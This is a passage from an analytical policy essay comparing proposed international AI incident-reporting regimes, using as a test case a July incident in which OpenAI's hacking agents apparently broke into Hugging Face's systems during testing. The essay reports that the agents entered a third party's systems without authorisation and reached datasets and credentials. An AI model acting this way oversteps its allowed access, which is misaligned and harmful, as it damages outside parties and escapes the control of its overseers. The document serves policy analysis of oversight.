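| October letter's registry | Yes | Presumably OpenAI | No date | Not listed |

Only the October letter clearly covers the case, and it was written with such cases in mind. But it does not specify what OpenAI would have had to send or by what date.

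Chesterman's clearinghouse fits this case better than its grade suggests, at least for a few days. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Chesterman worried about untraceable systems like this, and a body that gathered clues might have helped to find the owner. A secretariat like Gutierrez's could have issued a general warning that week, but it could not have named a system before OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July.

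The exact schemes give firmer answers. Under the EU Code, a serious enough attack on another company's systems would fall into the five-day category. The Commission could not have enforced the rules at the time, since its powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SAFE's list also covers the case, because the agents entered a third party's systems without authorisation, but the draft did not yet exist and OpenAI had not joined the alliance.

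Ortega's regime would have covered at most part of the July incident, because it applies only to systems that a developer has released to the public, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI might have had to report what the released agents did, if that weakened a claim in the agents' national security case, but it could have left out the unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well, and the July incident is a strong argument for requiring them to do so.

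### When the clock starts

The time limit matters less in this case than the event that starts it. The attack began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face had detected it by 16 July at the latest, and OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Applied to each of those dates, the time limits give these deadlines:

| Time limit | From the breach (11 July) | From detection (16 July) | From OpenAI's discovery (20 July) |
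|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Ortega) | 12 July | 17 July | 21 July |
| 48 hours (US-China memo) | 13 July | 18 July | 22 July |
| 5 days (EU Code) | 16 July | 21 July | 25 July |
| 4 business days (SAFE) | 16 July | 22 July | 24 July |

The memo counts reporting deadlines from the moment of the breach, so OpenAI would miss every deadline before it knew there was anything to report. This rule would put a developer that didn't know about a breach in the same position as a dishonest one, and a developer that is already late has less reason to hurry.

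Starting the time limits at detection is a little better. The two shorter limits still expire before 20 July, while the two longer ones leave OpenAI a day or two to write its report. But the victim detected the incident, and a developer can hardly be required to report because another company has noticed something in its own logs.

The rule in the third column is the fairest to the developer, and both Ortega and the EU Code come close to it. Under this rule, a 24-hour notice would have arrived ten days after the attack began and eight days after it ended. The rule also favours developers that do not look carefully for incidents. For example, OpenAI's failure to act on earlier warning signs would have postponed its deadline.

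The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to report when they have reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof. They must also look for signs of incidents in media reports, on social media and in incident databases. A developer that was testing hacking agents that week should presumably have checked its own records once Hugging Face published its disclosure.

An international body could go further and set two deadlines, one for victims and one for developers. A victim would report soon after detecting an incident, without having to know whose system was responsible. The body would forward the notice to every frontier developer and ask each to check its records and answer within, say, 48 hours. If Hugging Face had sent its notice on 16 July, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 18 July, two days before it actually found out. OpenAI might have missed that deadline, but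 it would already have been checking its records.

There would be few calls. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it.

The contents would have grown in the same way. On 16 July Hugging Face could describe the intrusion and say which datasets and credentials the agents had reached. After 20 July OpenAI could add the models and the test they came from. OpenAI gave the root cause in its technical report on 26 August. If SAFE's 30 days ran from 20 July, a preliminary public report would have been due on 19 August, about a week before the technical report, though the limit did not bind OpenAI. OpenAI had already described the incident at a conference on 5 August, which might have satisfied the rule.

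### Why the designs are vague

*International AI Institutions* found the early proposals vague in general. The simplest explanation is that in 2023 most of them were about choosing between a commission, a treaty and an agency, and few people draft reporting forms for a body that may never exist. There was also little within AI to copy, since the OECD's form, Ortega's regime and the EU Code all date from 2025.

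This explanation fits the observatory proposals well. It is less convincing for Belfield and for Scher and colleagues, who were willing to go into detail on other subjects. Belfield described how an auditor would send challenges to individual chips, and Scher and colleagues worked out when states must register a cluster. The October letter came out more than a year after the EU Code and could have included a deadline from the Code in one sentence. Open letters have to be short, but this one had room for detail on air-gapping.

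A second explanation is that framework conventions deliberately leave the details to later protocols. This can work, as it has in the EU, where the Act states the duty in a clause, the Code sets the deadlines and contents of reports, and the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

But the Act did settle who must report and to whom. Governments are most likely to disagree about these points, and an international text that left them to a protocol would postpone the dispute without making it easier to resolve.

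Defenders of a slow start can also cite the IAEA, whose model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after its founding. That is a fair reason not to expect an AI inspectorate soon, but it has little bearing on incident reports. States agreed on the 1986 Convention, including its list of what a report must contain, five months after Chernobyl. However, they needed a disaster of that scale to prompt them. The July case did far less damage, which may be why governments responded with calls and draft resolutions.

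The last explanation, and the hardest to dismiss, is that specific demands frighten companies and governments. Under Ortega's proposal, the agency would get logs, documents and some access to a model's internals. An American developer might agree to give these to the US government, but would hardly give them to an international body with Chinese staff.

But secrecy explains the gaps in only one column. A developer reveals nothing about its model by accepting a five-day deadline, or a rule that an escape from a test environment counts as an incident. Even the content requirements may meet less resistance than people expect. SAFE's draft asks members to preserve extremely sensitive records, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But his company helped draft it, and two of the developers with the most to disclose had not joined SAFE.

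Getting governments to agree is a separate problem from secrecy. With an exact definition of an incident, a government can see in advance which embarrassing events it would have to admit, while a vague definition lets every government sign. This gives diplomats a good reason to be vague, but it is a poor reason for researchers and campaigners, who are not negotiating with anybody and could include a numerical threshold in their proposals without losing signatories.

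### What an undefined duty costs

Nobody can budget for a reporting duty that doesn't specify how serious an incident must be to require a report. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents did major harm. If AI incidents were similar, a registry of all incidents would receive more than 100 times as many reports as a registry of major harms alone. Without a threshold, the registry's founders could not estimate within a factor of 100 how many analysts to hire, and developers could not estimate their own costs. Developers might well oppose even a modest duty for fear that it would require far more reporting.

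An undefined duty is also impossible to test. Applying the schemes that define the duty exactly to the July case reveals their faults. The memo's deadline would have passed a week before OpenAI knew, and Ortega's regime would have missed an unreleased model. A short amendment could fix either fault. The October letter seems to do better, but that is partly because it sets no deadline.

Vague wording does the most harm to enforcement. If a rule requires companies to report "severe" incidents "immediately", a company that files after three months can argue that the incident was not severe, or that it reported as soon as its investigation allowed. The problem is worse between states, because no regulator exists to decide what the terms mean, and a government that suspects another of concealing an incident cannot cite a broken rule.

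Delay also has drawbacks. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning national systems after countries have built them would be "costly and inefficient." Several jurisdictions have already started building theirs, and each new reporting law with its own definition makes a common form harder to introduce.

One objection is that early numbers are often wrong and then hard to change. The EU has had this trouble with the 10²⁵ FLOP training compute threshold that decides which models its strictest duties cover. The experts who chaired the drafting warned that it may soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggest that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. The US-China memo's $200,000 figure would probably become just as outdated.

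The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, but did not conclude that the EU should have left it open. They also asked for regular reviews of the safety chapter, for instance every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. An international design could treat its figures the same way. It could borrow the EU's five-day reporting deadline for cyberattacks, call it provisional, and set a date for the first review.
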